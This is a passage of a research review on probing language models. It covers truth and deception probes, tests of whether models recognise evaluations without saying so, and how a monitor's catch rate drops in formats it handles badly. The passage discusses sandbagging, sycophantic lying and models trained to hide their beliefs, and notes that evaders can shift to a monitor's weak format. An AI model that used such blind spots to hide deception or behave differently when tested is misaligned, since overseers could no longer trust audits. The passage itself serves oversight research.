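Function vectors may also be a poor place to look for something common to all formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that they differ even between two kinds of example prompt. Vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to complete "salty" in a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations. The vector for opposites favored "sweet" when it came from English examples, the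 beginnings of French words when it came from French examples, and an opening bracket when it came from multiple-choice questions.

The same heads drove the answer in all these formats, but their signals differed. Opiełka and colleagues also found other heads whose outputs depended more on the concept than on the format. Vectors from these heads favored "sweet" whichever format they came from, but were ineffective when the prompt contained no examples. The most stable representation of the concept therefore did not start the task. Lexical task heads seem to do both, since their signals work across formats and can start a task from a single word, at least when amplified.

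### One representation by two routes

Yang and colleagues' patching experiment provides evidence about the representation, because it inserts finished activations and skips the steps that produced them. The similar effects of the two averages are evidence that instructions and examples lead to partly interchangeable signals, but not that the model derives those signals in the same way.

Davidson and colleagues' comparison of heads is mainly evidence about the route, because these heads bring information about the task to the last token. Todd and colleagues found that the heads for examples attend mostly to the example answers, which a prompt with only an instruction doesn't have. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a route of this kind in more detail for prompts that label sentences with made-up words. About 20 heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B record each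 sentence's class at the label that follows it. About 90 later heads then find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. An instruction without examples has no such labels for the heads to read from.

To test whether the two mechanisms can be separated, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied each attention head's output by a learned value between 0 and 1. They found values that suppressed the model's ability to do a task when prompted one way, with instructions or with examples, without disrupting its ability when prompted the other way. But they also found that a model has many different sets of heads that are each sufficient for the same task. The results show that the two mechanisms can be separated, but not how much they overlap when the model runs normally.

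Comparing models before and after they are trained to follow instructions provides further evidence. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from trained models and added them to the corresponding base models, whose own instruction vectors were less effective. Three base models then did nearly as well as their trained versions, although the Llama-3.2 models showed little or no benefit. The three could apparently use the representation already, so the training may mainly have improved how they form it from an instruction.

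The two routes are a fairly good candidate for multiple realization. Across Davidson and colleagues' tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85 percent both with ten examples and with its five best instructions, so overall accuracy was the same even though the heads differed. Whether the routes perform the same function depends on how finely that function is described. Both identify the task the prompt sets, but inferring a rule from examples is a different job from reading a stated rule. Yang and colleagues expect these early steps to differ, but neither group traced which components feed the lexical task heads under each kind of prompt.

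## Case: detecting false statements and lies

A model seems to form partly interchangeable representations of a task from instructions and from examples. A similar question is whether a model represents "this statement is false" in the same way in every format. The answer matters because researchers train linear probes on simple statements, hoping to detect lies in very different text.

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. If the activations for true statements are further along this direction than those for false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

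### Why a probe fails on a new format

A truth probe that works on one format can fail on another for at least three reasons:

- A misleading feature. The probe learned something about its training prompts that went along with truth there but doesn't in the new format.
- A different direction. The model represents truth in the new format, but along a direction that the probe's weights don't pick up.
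- Missing information. The model doesn't represent truth in the new format at all, perhaps because it can't tell whether the statement is true.

Only a different direction for each format would mean that the model represents one property in two ways. If the probe relied on a misleading feature, the fault is in the probe. If the model lacks the information in one format, the case resembles a model that cannot add numbers written as words.

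Training a new probe on the new format is a test for missing information. If the new probe works, the information is there, and the old probe failed for one of the other two reasons. To decide between those, one can look for a single probe that works on both formats. But such a probe might merely add up two directions:

score = (w_A + w_B) · h

Here h is the activation, and w_A and w_B are the weights that work on formats A and B. If w_B gives true and false statements in format A about the same score, and w_A does the same in format B, the sum works on both formats even if they share no direction. Rai and colleagues' circuits from mixed tasks had the same problem. A probe that works on a format it wasn't trained on is better evidence of a shared direction.

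### Plain statements

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that worked across topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether their probes could have relied on wording by training a classifier on the words alone. After training on size comparisons, this classifier correctly judged about 49 percent of statements that translated Spanish words into English, while the original probes correctly judged about 97 percent. The wording therefore doesn't explain the transfer, although other features might, such as the probability the model assigns to a statement.

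Whether a probe transfers can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. The early probes had learned a misleading feature that reverses when a sentence contains "not".

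Probes could detect the truth of simple facts in earlier layers than the truth of sums. Yet at layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on factual statements. Checking a sum and recalling where a city is probably require different processes, so the model seems to arrive at the same representation of truth in two different ways.

Poulis and colleagues also changed the format by putting "Is the following correct?" before the same statement. Probes for simple facts then failed in some layers, and new probes found directions almost at right angles to the old ones.

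### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of cases in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with statements from five domains: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics.

They added two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user had claimed expertise and given a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie told to please the user. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and supplied a true or false statement as its reply. They labeled the true statements as lies because these went against the instruction.

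Every probe scored above 0.95 on the domain it was trained on. Probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying.

A probe trained on sycophantic lies can detect them, so the failure on these lies can't be due to missing information. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well in each one as the best separate probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it.

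Ying and colleagues note that this probe could be a sum of separate directions. A better test is to leave sycophantic lies out of the probe's training data. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored only 0.62 on these lies in the chat model, compared with 0.74 in the base model. Chat training seems to have made the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more, though they did not test whether one causes the other.

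The failure on the dishonest-person prompts is harder to interpret because their labels depend on what the user expects as well as on what is true. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which is below chance and what we would expect if it had partly learned to recognize truth with the labels reversed. Finding two probes that detect different properties is not evidence that a model represents one property in two ways.

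### Measuring the angle between two probes

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine. For probes with weights a and b,

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ describes how the activations on the test prompts vary. Leaving out Σ gives the ordinary cosine.

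As a made-up example, suppose an activation has two independent components, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But the second component hardly varies across prompts, so both probes rank prompts almost entirely by the first, and their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 components, but most of the variation is along a small number of directions, so the ordinary cosine can mislead in the same way.

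Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit follows partly from how the measure is defined. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test prompts, so a high value means that the probes rank those prompts similarly. If the test domain's own probe is almost perfect, any probe that agrees with it will also do well.

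The result still weakens one argument for separate representations, which is that the probe directions for different inputs are nearly at right angles. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses this to explain why probes fail to transfer between tasks, and Poulis and colleagues also found directions nearly at right angles for plain and questioned statements. Both studies used the ordinary cosine, which was also close to 0 for most of Ying and colleagues' pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

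### Removing directions and steering with them

To find directions specific to one domain, Ying and colleagues first removed those that worked in many:

1. Train a probe on all domains and record its direction.
2. Delete that direction from every activation and train a new probe on what remains.
3. Repeat this several times, then do the same for groups of similar domains.
4. Train probes on single domains using whatever information is left.

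The first five directions each worked in all the domains, even though they were at right angles to one another. The probes from step 4 still did well on their own domain but were near chance on the others. In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted the information that predicts one kind of truth. Probes trained on another kind then transferred to some domains and failed on others, which suggests some directions are shared by only a few domains.

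*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for deception, where deleting directions one after another removed only some of the signal.

Some of the domain-specific directions could represent features that only correlate with truth in this dataset. A language model wrote most of the statements, and its false statements about logic may differ from its true ones in ways unrelated to truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

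They also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they shifted the activity of one MLP block along each direction while the model answered factual questions, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which made the right answer about 5 percent more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which made the right answer about 7 percent less likely relative to the wrong one.

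These effects are small, and the test favored directions learned from facts. The general direction also contained information about sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to such lies did even more harm. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses separate directions for separate domains. But it suggests that a direction can be useful for reading truth without the model relying on it, as Tiwari and colleagues found for many of the features in their truth probe.

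### Retraining the probe for each format

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French or Spanish, or changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered version.

In this design, a lower score means that less information about truth is available in the activations the probe reads. The new probe may still learn an accidental feature of its training prompts, but the test prompts share that feature, so it can only raise the score. A change in direction can't lower the score either, because the new probe can use whichever direction works best.

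In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored at least 0.96 on the original statements, and their scores declined as the text became less probable to the model. Results were similar across datasets and for most of the ten models. The scores of a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe, declined about as fast. Translation lowered scores especially sharply, even though the translated statements were no less probable to the model.

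Negation did not hurt the neural-network probe's performance, which fits Poulis and colleagues' finding that "not" causes problems for some probes rather than for the model.

The information may have been at other tokens, since Haller and colleagues looked only at the last token of each statement. Heavy typos can also hide a name, and machine translation can change a statement's meaning. But when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true, its judgments worsened even faster than the probes'. This suggests that the model often could no longer determine the answer, rather than that it had switched to another representation of truth.

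The probes also worsened about as fast on questions that the model had answered correctly. However, the model had answered them in their original wording, so it might have answered them incorrectly in the altered wording.

Retraining can also show that the information is there after all. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, that probe scored 0.57 and a retrained probe scored 0.82. For sums with three operations, even a retrained probe reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. This score may be low because the model couldn't check those sums, but the researchers didn't test its answers.

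### Probes trained to detect deception

Lie detectors need to recognize what a model is doing as well as whether a statement is true. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on lies that Qwen2.5-1.5B told about geography, science or history. Each probe separated lies from honest answers in the other two topics with an AUROC of 1.0.

But every lie followed the same role-play instructions, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template. Transfer across topics can't rule this out because the template never changed. When Nyoma trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, the average score fell to about 0.87 within a family of models and 0.82 between families. These scores are well above chance, but the model is told to deceive in both formats, and the probe could be detecting that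 instruction.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to tell whether the model was repeating a fact after an instruction to be honest or after one to be deceptive. They varied the wording of the two instructions, the layer, the facts and the choice of tokens. The wording explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the facts and 0.6 percent for the tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0 percent. These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each choice, but the difference is very large.

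They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The researchers picked the last group of probes after seeing the results, so luck accounts for some of the improvement. In a fairer test on new data for each type of deception, the probe written for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

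Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes several forms and that each needs its own probe. Probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was present. But a probe trained to tell two instructions apart can easily pick up features that have little to do with deception. The results don't distinguish this from the model representing each kind of deception differently. Many of the 16 probes also gave similar scores to the same responses, so the model probably has fewer than 16 separate representations.

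### Finding the part that transfers

Even if a probe has learned a misleading feature, its training data may still contain a direction that transfers. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) looked for such a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study trained a probe on role-play deception and tested it on reports that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test).

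They described each activation by its 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most. They then selected a few components that helped on the new dataset, but learned the weights only from role-play:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all information | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
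| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

About 15 components were enough. The weights came from role-play, so the success of these probes suggests that the two datasets share a direction and that the ordinary probe had mixed it with features specific to role-play. Choosing the components required labels from the new dataset. When a language model instead chose components by reading examples, its choices closed 78 percent of the gap for insider trading but only 25 percent for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset, so results may differ for other combinations.

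### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the misleading features directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two other models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say.

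Many earlier probes could separate the two sets of answers, but the instructions differed too. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instructions. In a further test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". Results for Llama with four of the probes were:

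| Training data | Different instructions | Same character | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes had largely learned to detect whether an answer followed its instructions. The researchers trained the new probe on data that included instructions to answer wrongly, so that compliance no longer correlated with truth. Its perfect score on the rule test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to keep the probe from relying on compliance. The score of 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained none of the characters. It suggests that Llama represents truth similarly when it answers plainly and when it plays a character,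 and that the earlier probes had missed this representation.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found an apparently opposite result in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on simple questions, some of which followed an instruction to give opposite answers. After a conversation in which the model appeared to claim consciousness, the probe scored false answers about the model's consciousness as more factual than true ones. Its scores for answers to general science questions hardly changed. When two copies of the model argued for and against being conscious, the representation switched back and forth as the role changed.

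The model may represent truth differently in each role, or the probe may still have relied on a misleading feature, such as what the current character would say. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe scored at least 0.900 on all of their models, including Gemma 3 27B. This result favors the second explanation. But they used single questions, and a long conversation may change a model's representations more. Testing their probe on Lampinen and colleagues' conversations would help show which explanation is right.

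Lies that a model tells on instruction may also differ from lies it has learned to tell. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that probes detected instructed lies across 31 models but did much worse on models trained to hide what they believed. One can't tell which of the three reasons is responsible without retraining the probes on those models.

### One direction, several or a spectrum

Some researchers conclude that models have one general truth direction, and others conclude that they have several. Ying and colleagues propose a spectrum, in which general directions exist alongside directions that work in only one or a few domains.

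For plain statements, the evidence favors a shared direction from the middle layers onward. Probes transfer between topics with no useful overlap in wording, and even from statements about sums to statements of fact. For lies, many of the probe failures that seemed to show several directions now seem to come from faults in the training data, since changing the data or selecting better components restored much of the performance. But sandbagging and sycophantic lies remain hard to detect without training examples of them, so they may still have different directions.

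The spectrum fits nearly all these results, partly because it is compatible with almost any mixture of successful and failed transfer. The proposal would be easier to test if it predicted which domains share a direction before anyone trained a probe on them. Training a probe on every domain except one, then testing it on the one left out, would also show whether the general direction is more than a sum of the directions for the domains in its training data.

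## Case: detecting whether a model registers that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A probe for it is harder to check than a lie detector, because researchers who build lie detectors know which statements are false, but nobody knows whether the model took a given prompt for a test.

Auditors want to know whether a model registers that it is being tested, because a test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. The usual measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5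 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Asking also has a drawback, because the question itself introduces the idea of a test.

A probe avoids both problems. The simplest way to build one is to collect activations on prompts that belong to tests, such as benchmark questions, and on ordinary user requests, and then subtract one average from the other:

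direction = average activation on test prompts − average activation on ordinary prompts

Some researchers build probes from prompts that mention testing rather than from real benchmark questions. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, and contrasted its activations on the answers "Yes" and "No". The resulting direction separated 200 test questions from 200 user requests with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions. But a direction built from true-or-false questions about ordinary facts scored 0.795 on the same prompts, so a score of about 0.8 is weak evidence that a probe detects anything specific to being tested.

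### Separating layout from purpose

Benchmark questions and user requests differ in more than their purpose. Many benchmark questions have a fixed layout with lettered options, while users write however they like. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose with four sets of prompts:

| | From a test | From a user |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from three standard benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
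| Conversational | Opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning | User requests as written |

A language model did the rewriting, and Devbunova removed any answers it had added. The original user requests were about as long as the benchmark questions, so length could not distinguish them.

Devbunova trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first was the usual kind, trained only on benchmark questions and original user requests. The second learned from all four sets. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labeled "evaluation" in layer 24:

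| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Original user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The usual probe's labels matched the layout almost perfectly and did not depend on where the prompts came from. Results in other layers were similar. When Devbunova had the user requests rewritten in formal academic language without the benchmark layout, the probe labeled almost none of them "evaluation", so tone was not the reason.

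The second probe's success suggests that the activations contain more than layout. But Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources it was trained on, so it may have learned to recognize those sources, for example by the style of the dialogue lines or the rewriting model's phrasing. It is unknown whether the probe would work on a fifth format. The closest test used 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, and the probe labeled none of them "evaluation". That may not be a failure, since most of these prompts are harmful requests that a malicious user might write.

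The labels record where a prompt came from, not whether the model registers it as a test. The opening line of a dialogue gives little sign of being a test item, while a user's request with four lettered options looks just like one. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 models and asked them to classify each as a test or ordinary use. The best AUROC was only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, classified nearly all the rewritten user requests as tests. So the usual probe's 94.5 percent is an error if the probe is meant to detect real tests, but it may be roughly right about what the model would classify as a test, which is what an auditor wants to know.

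### Thirty-six ways to frame the same task

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) left the task text unchanged and varied only the framing around it. Six framings announced a test and six described ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairs of a test framing and an ordinary-use framing produced its own direction. Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used. The score was the largest distance between the direction's AUROC and 0.5 in any layer.

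Other researchers had used such scores to compare models and reached different conclusions. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that the score rises with model size across 15 models. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found that the score rose and fell unevenly in one model family and declined with size in another.

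Noël could produce either trend by changing the framing. In the next table, the test framing is always the same and tells the model that human supervisors are watching a trial. Only the framing for ordinary use changes. The models are four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters:

| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
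| Model that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who chose the third would conclude the opposite. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but chance variation in the test prompts doesn't explain the differences between framings. When Noël split those prompts in half, the trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78 across the 36 pairs. Positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families.

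The directions also changed with the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. The first figure is high partly because the same task appears on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancels out. The second is an ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues found can be low even for probes that rank prompts similarly. The changes in the scores are therefore better evidence that the framing matters than the cosines are.

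In the 400 test prompts, the test questions are multiple-choice and the user requests are not. Because of this difference, a classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that responds to format can therefore score well without any connection to testing. To estimate how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël rebuilt Manek's directions after randomly switching which answer in each pair counted as the test answer. The rebuilt directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores.

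### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël also calculated how much of the variation in the scores comes from the models and how much from the framings. The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices. It divides the variance of the scores into variance components, one for each source of variation and one for each combination of sources.

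Suppose that two models have these made-up scores:

| | Framing A | Framing B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Larger model | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The larger model's average is 0.01 above the overall average of 0.20, and framing A's is 0.02 above it. If these two effects simply added up, the larger model would score 0.23 under framing A. It scores 0.27, and the extra 0.04 belongs to the interaction, meaning the way this model responds to this framing. The other three scores also differ by 0.04 from what the averages predict. Squaring the effects gives the variance from each source:

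model: 0.01² = 0.0001

framing: 0.02² = 0.0004

interaction: 0.04² = 0.0016

The total is 0.0021, so the model accounts for about 5 percent of the variance and the interaction for 76 percent. Noël's calculation also includes the choice of test prompts and allows for the small number of models and framings. For the four Qwen2.5 models, the model accounts for 0.8 percent of the variance in that calculation.

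Adding more test prompts would make each of the four scores in the example more precise, but the larger model would still be 0.10 ahead under framing A and 0.06 behind under framing B. Averaging over many framings would help, because the interaction raises a model's score under some framings and lowers it under others. The formula for the reliability of a comparison between models shows the same thing:

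reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F the variance from the interaction of model and framing, I the variance from the interaction of model and test prompts, and R the remaining variance. The number of framings is k, and the number of groups of test prompts is n. Adding test prompts reduces I/n but does not change F/k, and Noël's figures imply that F is more than 40 times as large as M. With one framing and one group of test prompts, the reliability is 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54, still below the conventional standard of 0.80. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) applies the same idea to asking models directly, averaging a model's answers to several differently worded questions.

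The 0.8 percent figure describes differences between four models of one family. If all four register tests about equally well, the share for the model will be low even though they do register tests. The reliability also varied between families, reaching 0.26 in one analysis. Noël found that the rising trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues remained after correcting for the choice of the best layer, with the correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56. That correction doesn't address the framing, so another framing might have given a different trend.

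Besides the framing, published descriptions often leave out details such as which layers are used and whether the average includes blank tokens. When Noël compared 12 versions of the method that all fit one published description, the choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, far more than the choice of model did.

### Evidence that models do represent being tested

Neither critic denies that models represent being tested. Devbunova says the results show that the usual probes fail to isolate such a representation, not that it is absent. Noël likewise describes the findings as a claim about the measurement method and leaves open what models represent.

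Some researchers have used closely matched prompts to keep the probe from picking up layout or topic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Tim Tian Hua and colleagues. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction derived from these pairs distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real user requests, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. Random directions averaged about 0.5, partly because every direction has an opposite that ranks the prompts in reverse.

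Matching the pairs controls the data used to build the direction, but not the data used to test it. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark questions and user requests differ in topic, style and length. Noël also matched the pairs, and their scores still depended on the framing. In one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, averaging over all tokens gave a direction whose sign depended on the benchmark. A cut-off set on two other benchmarks then misclassified most of the honesty questions.

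Interventions give better evidence that the direction is related to testing. Heidari and colleagues added it to the activations of four models as they answered. Another language model rated the answers from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points at the most effective settings. However, without the intervention, the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

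Nayan and colleagues also report that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they reworded the prompts, even though the rewording made one model's own judgments much worse. They conclude that the representation does not depend on format. This seems too strong, because they used the same collection of prompts that Noël found separable by words alone. If the reworded test questions kept their answer options, the probe could still have relied on those.

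To get the missing labels, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol labels each prompt by the model's judgment instead of the prompt's source. The model used it on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge benchmark, but on only 5.0 percent of harmful requests from a safety benchmark. When the instructions stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 percent on every set of prompts, including MMLU, so the symbol doesn't depend on layout alone.

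The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared, using ten probes built on the original model. Four were directions from contrasting prompts, and their median AUROC over four sets of prompts was between 0.45 and 0.56, about chance. The best of the other six reached 0.66. One of the four directions, from Hua and colleagues, scored 0.93 on one benchmark, but every prompt in that benchmark began with one of two words, and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

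Adding the same direction to the activations raised the share of harmful requests that received the symbol from 5 to 41 percent. A direction can therefore push a model toward treating a prompt as a test even though it poorly predicts when the model does so without intervention. The probes may have performed poorly partly because the extra training changed the model's representations. Donnelly and colleagues studied only one model with this training.

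### Why this is not a case of several mechanisms

Directions that differ from one framing to the next could suggest that a model has many ways of representing a test. A simpler explanation is that a framing conveys more than whether there is a test. The one about supervisors also mentions transcripts and unusual behavior, and the one about private chat mentions an ordinary person's day. Subtracting one from the other gives roughly

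direction = T + details of the test framing − details of the ordinary framing

where T stands for whatever all the pairs have in common. Noël attributes 27.3 percent of the variance in the directions to this common part, 39.9 percent to the test framing and 31.5 percent to the ordinary one. These shares are enough to explain the average cosine of 0.37. One in seven pairs of directions has the same test framing and one in seven has the same ordinary framing, so the expected average is 0.273 + (0.399 + 0.315)/7, or about 0.375. A model with a single representation of being tested could therefore produce all 36 directions. So could a model with none, if T is something else that the test framings share, such as the idea of being watched.

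Devbunova's first probe learned a misleading feature because layout and purpose always went together in its training data. Misleading features are one of the three reasons a truth probe can fail on a new format.

This case therefore shows that a measurement varies with format, which is not evidence that the model has several mechanisms. Polger and Shapiro's first condition requires the model to perform the same function in both formats, and for most of these prompts nobody has established that the model registers a test at all. To show that there are two mechanisms, researchers would have to start with two formats in which the model clearly registers a test, for instance because it uses a symbol like "§" in both. They would then have to find one direction whose deletion stops the symbol only in the first format, and another whose deletion stops it only in the second.

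## What an audit built on one probe dataset can show

An auditor can examine a model only with a limited set of prompts, known as a probe dataset, but usually wants to draw a conclusion about the model's behavior in general. The reasoning goes like this:

1. On these prompts, the model produces the behavior by a certain mechanism, or a probe detects the behavior.
2. Other prompts are like these in the ways that matter.
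3. Therefore the same mechanism or probe works for the behavior in general.

The audit provides evidence only for step 1. Testing more prompts in the same format strengthens the evidence for that step but adds none for step 2. If the model uses a different mechanism for another format, Kim's argument implies that the results are not evidence about that format, just as samples of jadeite are not evidence about nephrite.

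Step 2 has different requirements for circuits and probes. A circuit found on one format describes another only if the model uses the same mechanism for both. Even when the mechanism is the same, a probe can fail on a new format if the probe has learned a misleading feature.

### An average can hide a weak format

Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of misconduct in ordinary chat but only 30 percent in a second format, which makes up 5 percent of traffic. If misconduct is equally common in both formats, the monitor catches

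0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.9555

or about 95.6 percent of it. If all the misconduct is in the second format, the monitor catches 30 percent. More generally, if a share s of the misconduct is in the second format,

share caught = 0.99 − 0.69 × s

If half of the misconduct occurs in the format the monitor handles badly, the monitor catches 64.5 percent of all misconduct. The overall score therefore depends on where misconduct occurs as well as on the monitor, and people who want to evade the monitor can switch to that format.

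### How many formats an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor draws n formats at random from all those in use, and the monitor passes a reliable test on every one. If a share q of all formats would fail, the probability of drawing n that pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the share that would fail:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Formats tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share of formats that fail |
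|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The sample size n is the number of formats tested, so ten thousand prompts in one format give a precise result for that format but leave n at 1 and the bound at 95 percent.

Auditors usually can't draw formats at random, because nobody has a complete list of them. They tend to choose formats they already have data for. Some of these may be close variants of one another, so twenty formats may provide much less evidence than twenty independent draws. New formats can also come into use after the audit. The bound applies to the share of formats that fail, which can differ greatly from the share of traffic in those formats. To bound the share of traffic, the auditor would have to draw formats in proportion to how often people use them.

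### What probes for harmful requests learn

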